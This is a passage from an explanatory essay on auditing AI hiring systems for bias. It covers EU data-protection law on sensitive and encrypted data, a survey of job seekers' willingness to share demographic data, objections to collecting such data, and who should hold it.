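In the EU, an estimate of a sensitive attribute probably counts as special category data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall into the special categories even if they reveal a sensitive attribute only by inference, and in 2023 that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. This covers an ethnicity estimate attached to a person's name. It may also cover a randomised answer, but the argument for that weakens as more noise is added.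 Under strong privacy settings, the answer reveals almost nothing about one person's group, and neither ruling addressed information that weak.

Lawyers disagree most about whether encrypted data are personal. Some say they are if anybody could link them to an individual, while others say it depends on whether the particular holder could reasonably do so. In 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data need not be personal for every recipient. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the European Commission wanted to write the second view into the GDPR, so that data would not be personal for a company without reasonable means of identifying the person. In its March 2026 *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi welcomed a draft from the member states that appeared to drop the change.

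EU member states settled their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the GDPR's definition stands for now.

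Even the Commission's version might not have settled the matter for secret shares, because it concerned whether a company can identify the person. In the hiring protocol, the employer knows who each candidate is but can't read the attribute, while the third party reads the attribute and knows the candidate only by a pseudonym. He and colleagues cautiously ask for explicit consent anyway.

Whether a share is still sensitive personal data also matters under Article 4a. If it is, a vendor that splits an attribute and sends one share to a regulator has broken the ban on passing the data on. If it isn't, multi-party computation could be the kind of state-of-the-art protection the article requires.

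### Would people take part?

Some of the same researchers asked job seekers what would make them share their data under such a protocol. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* describes a survey of 833 people in European countries where the GDPR applies, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The researchers analysed 795 responses. They recruited 300 extra non-white participants, so about 40% of the sample was non-white. In the sample, 74% had a university-level education.

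Participants first saw an illustrated explanation of biased hiring and of how computing on split data works, and had to answer three questions about it correctly. Then, five times, they saw two versions of the protocol that differed in up to seven features and picked one or neither. The researchers calculated from these choices how much each feature mattered to participants. Afterwards, participants ranked the features directly and rated each option on a seven-point scale. The table shows these ratings converted to scores from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable).

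| Feature | Lowest-rated option | Highest-rated option | Weight in choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | None: 40.3 | $5 gift card: 79.9 | 23.6% |
| Who stores the data | Specialised company: 56.7 | Research centre: 76.9 | 20.3% |
| Goal | Treat similar individuals similarly: 68.8 | Select the most qualified: 79.1 | 19.2% |
| Protection | Anonymise and encrypt: 76.2 | Also split between parties: 86.5 | 15.1% |
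| Data requested | Demographics only: 66.7 | Also hiring decisions and qualifications: 75.3 | 10.8% |
| Who runs the monitoring | Company that develops the system: 63.5 | Auditor or regulator: 73.6 | 6.0% |
| Use of the data | Evaluate the system: 72.0 | Develop and evaluate it: 78.5 | 5.0% |

Splitting the data between parties raised acceptance by about 10 points, so people seem to value the main thing multi-party computation offers. Payment raised acceptance far more, and without it the average score fell below the scale's midpoint.

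The results were different when people ranked the features directly. Protection came first with 19.1% of the weight, and payment got only 7.8%. The weights from the choices also depend on the options offered. Payment ranged from nothing to $5, and a wider range would probably have given it more weight.

The researchers had not expected people to prefer giving more data for wider use. They suggest that participants thought this would contribute more to fairness. That is plausible, but using the data to develop a system also carries more risk, because the finished model can leak information about the people whose data trained it.

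Non-white participants were more accepting than white participants of the weaker protection (80.2 against 73.6) and of storage by a company (60.9 against 54.0). People who had faced discrimination in job applications gave the protection method less weight in their choices. This is encouraging for audits, which need these groups most, but it also means that the people with most to lose from a leak may accept worse terms. Payment could skew the sample, because the $5 card appealed more to men and to people under 45. It may also conflict with the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given, and the researchers recommend keeping payments moderate.

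These scores don't predict how many candidates would take part. The choices were hypothetical, and people who sign up for paid surveys are probably more willing than most to answer questions for money. When LinkedIn actually asked its US members about their race, about 6% answered.

The survey also described the stronger protection a little too favourably. It told participants that no single party would have full access to their sensitive data, but the third party briefly sees each attribute before splitting it, as in the InfoJobs protocol.

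### The dispute over collecting the data at all

The basic argument for collection is that nobody can correct a bias they haven't measured. Andrus and Villeneuve, who worked at the non-profit Partnership on AI, accept much of this. Without demographic data, they write, companies tend to release a system, learn of an egregious failure from individual reports, and then patch that failure. Google, for example, removed the label "gorilla" from its photo software after the software applied it to Black people. Less blatant discrimination can stay hidden. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states and localities similarly obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were by leaving race out of their records.

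Their objections concern what happens to the data and who decides what the data mean. Data collected for one purpose tend to be reused for others. The US government built a tool called PATTERN from demographic and criminal records to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although the data had never been intended for that purpose.

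Collection can also extend surveillance of groups that governments and companies already watch closely. US immigration authorities, for example, bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Refusing to share data offers limited protection, because data about some members of a group can expose others who shared nothing. People may respond by withholding information. Far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status on the dating app after learning that it had passed this information to analytics firms.

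Misclassification is a different kind of harm. The race a person identifies with, the race they report on a form and the race strangers perceive can all differ, and an audit that records the wrong one can miss discrimination. For example, if an employer reacts to how candidates look, their self-reported race may not reveal it. Airbnb measures perceived race for this reason.

Sometimes the categories are flawed. A form that offers only two genders has no correct answer for a non-binary person, and a single category for all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders hides the groups within it that fare worst. Andrus and Villeneuve add that some identities change over time, so people should at least be able to update their answers. Treating race as a fixed trait can also lead analysts to blame a group for a gap that discrimination caused.

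The objection most relevant to an untrusted vendor is that whoever holds the data usually gets to define fairness. A company can choose a measure on which it does well and adjust its system until the number looks right, without improving anyone's treatment. Encryption doesn't prevent this. Andrus and Villeneuve say cryptographic methods protect people from identification but don't give them control over which data exist, what the categories are or how anyone uses the results.

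They don't rule out collecting the data, but they recommend starting from what the affected groups want, and note that interviews and small studies can also reveal unequal treatment. Such studies are good at finding a form that excludes people, but much less likely to find a five-point gap in loan approvals, which no single applicant can see. For that kind of discrimination, the argument for measurement seems hard to answer, and the objections are better reasons to keep the data from the vendor than to not collect it.

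### Who should hold them?

Article 4a's permission covers providers and deployers, but people in the survey were less willing to have the monitoring run by the company behind the system than by an auditor or regulator.

| Holder | Likely legal route in the EU | Survey score | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Article 4a | 63.5 for running the monitoring | Can misuse the data and choose what to measure |
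| Regulator | A law that gives it this task | 73.6 for running the monitoring | Puts sensitive data in the hands of the state |
| Independent trust | Explicit consent | 76.9 (research centre) or 72.8 (non-profit) for storing the data | Needs volunteers, money and the vendor's cooperation |
| Individual | Depends on whether what leaves the device is personal data | Not asked | Nobody can check the answers |

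US mortgage lending shows that a vendor can hold the data under outside scrutiny. Many lenders must report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex to the federal government, together with the decision on each loan. The government publishes much of this data, so outsiders can look for gaps between groups, but they still depend on the lender to record the facts honestly.

A regulator has no commercial reason to misuse the data, but Andrus and Villeneuve warn that governments can use demographic data to detain and deport people. A regulator may not need to hold the data itself, because the amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documentation about a system, if necessary by having another authority request it from the provider or deployer. That gives them the vendor's account of its tests, but not an independent measurement.

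Andrus and Villeneuve see the most promise in data trusts and data cooperatives. In a trust, an independent trustee looks after data that people have volunteered and decides who may use them. In a cooperative, the members pool their data and govern them together. Either could run the third party's side of an encrypted audit. Either could also let the people who contribute data choose the categories and the kind of unfairness to test for, which no cryptographic protocol does. Some Indigenous tribes have done something similar by running their own data collection and rejecting outside definitions of membership based on "blood quantum", the share of a person's ancestry that counts as Indigenous.

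If a trust pays people for their data, poorer people may give up more of their privacy. Its members' data can still reveal things about people who never joined. The trust would also need expertise in measuring discrimination.

People can avoid relying on any holder by keeping the attribute on their own device and sending only a randomised answer or secret shares. This gives them the most control, because they can refuse each new use. But randomised answers require much larger samples, and no auditor can tell whether the original answers were true.

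A trust or a group of individuals can't audit a vendor that withholds its decisions. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that such bodies will form unless outside pressure compels the company to deal with discrimination. Article 4a creates no such pressure for most AI systems, and federal enforcement in the United States is weakening.
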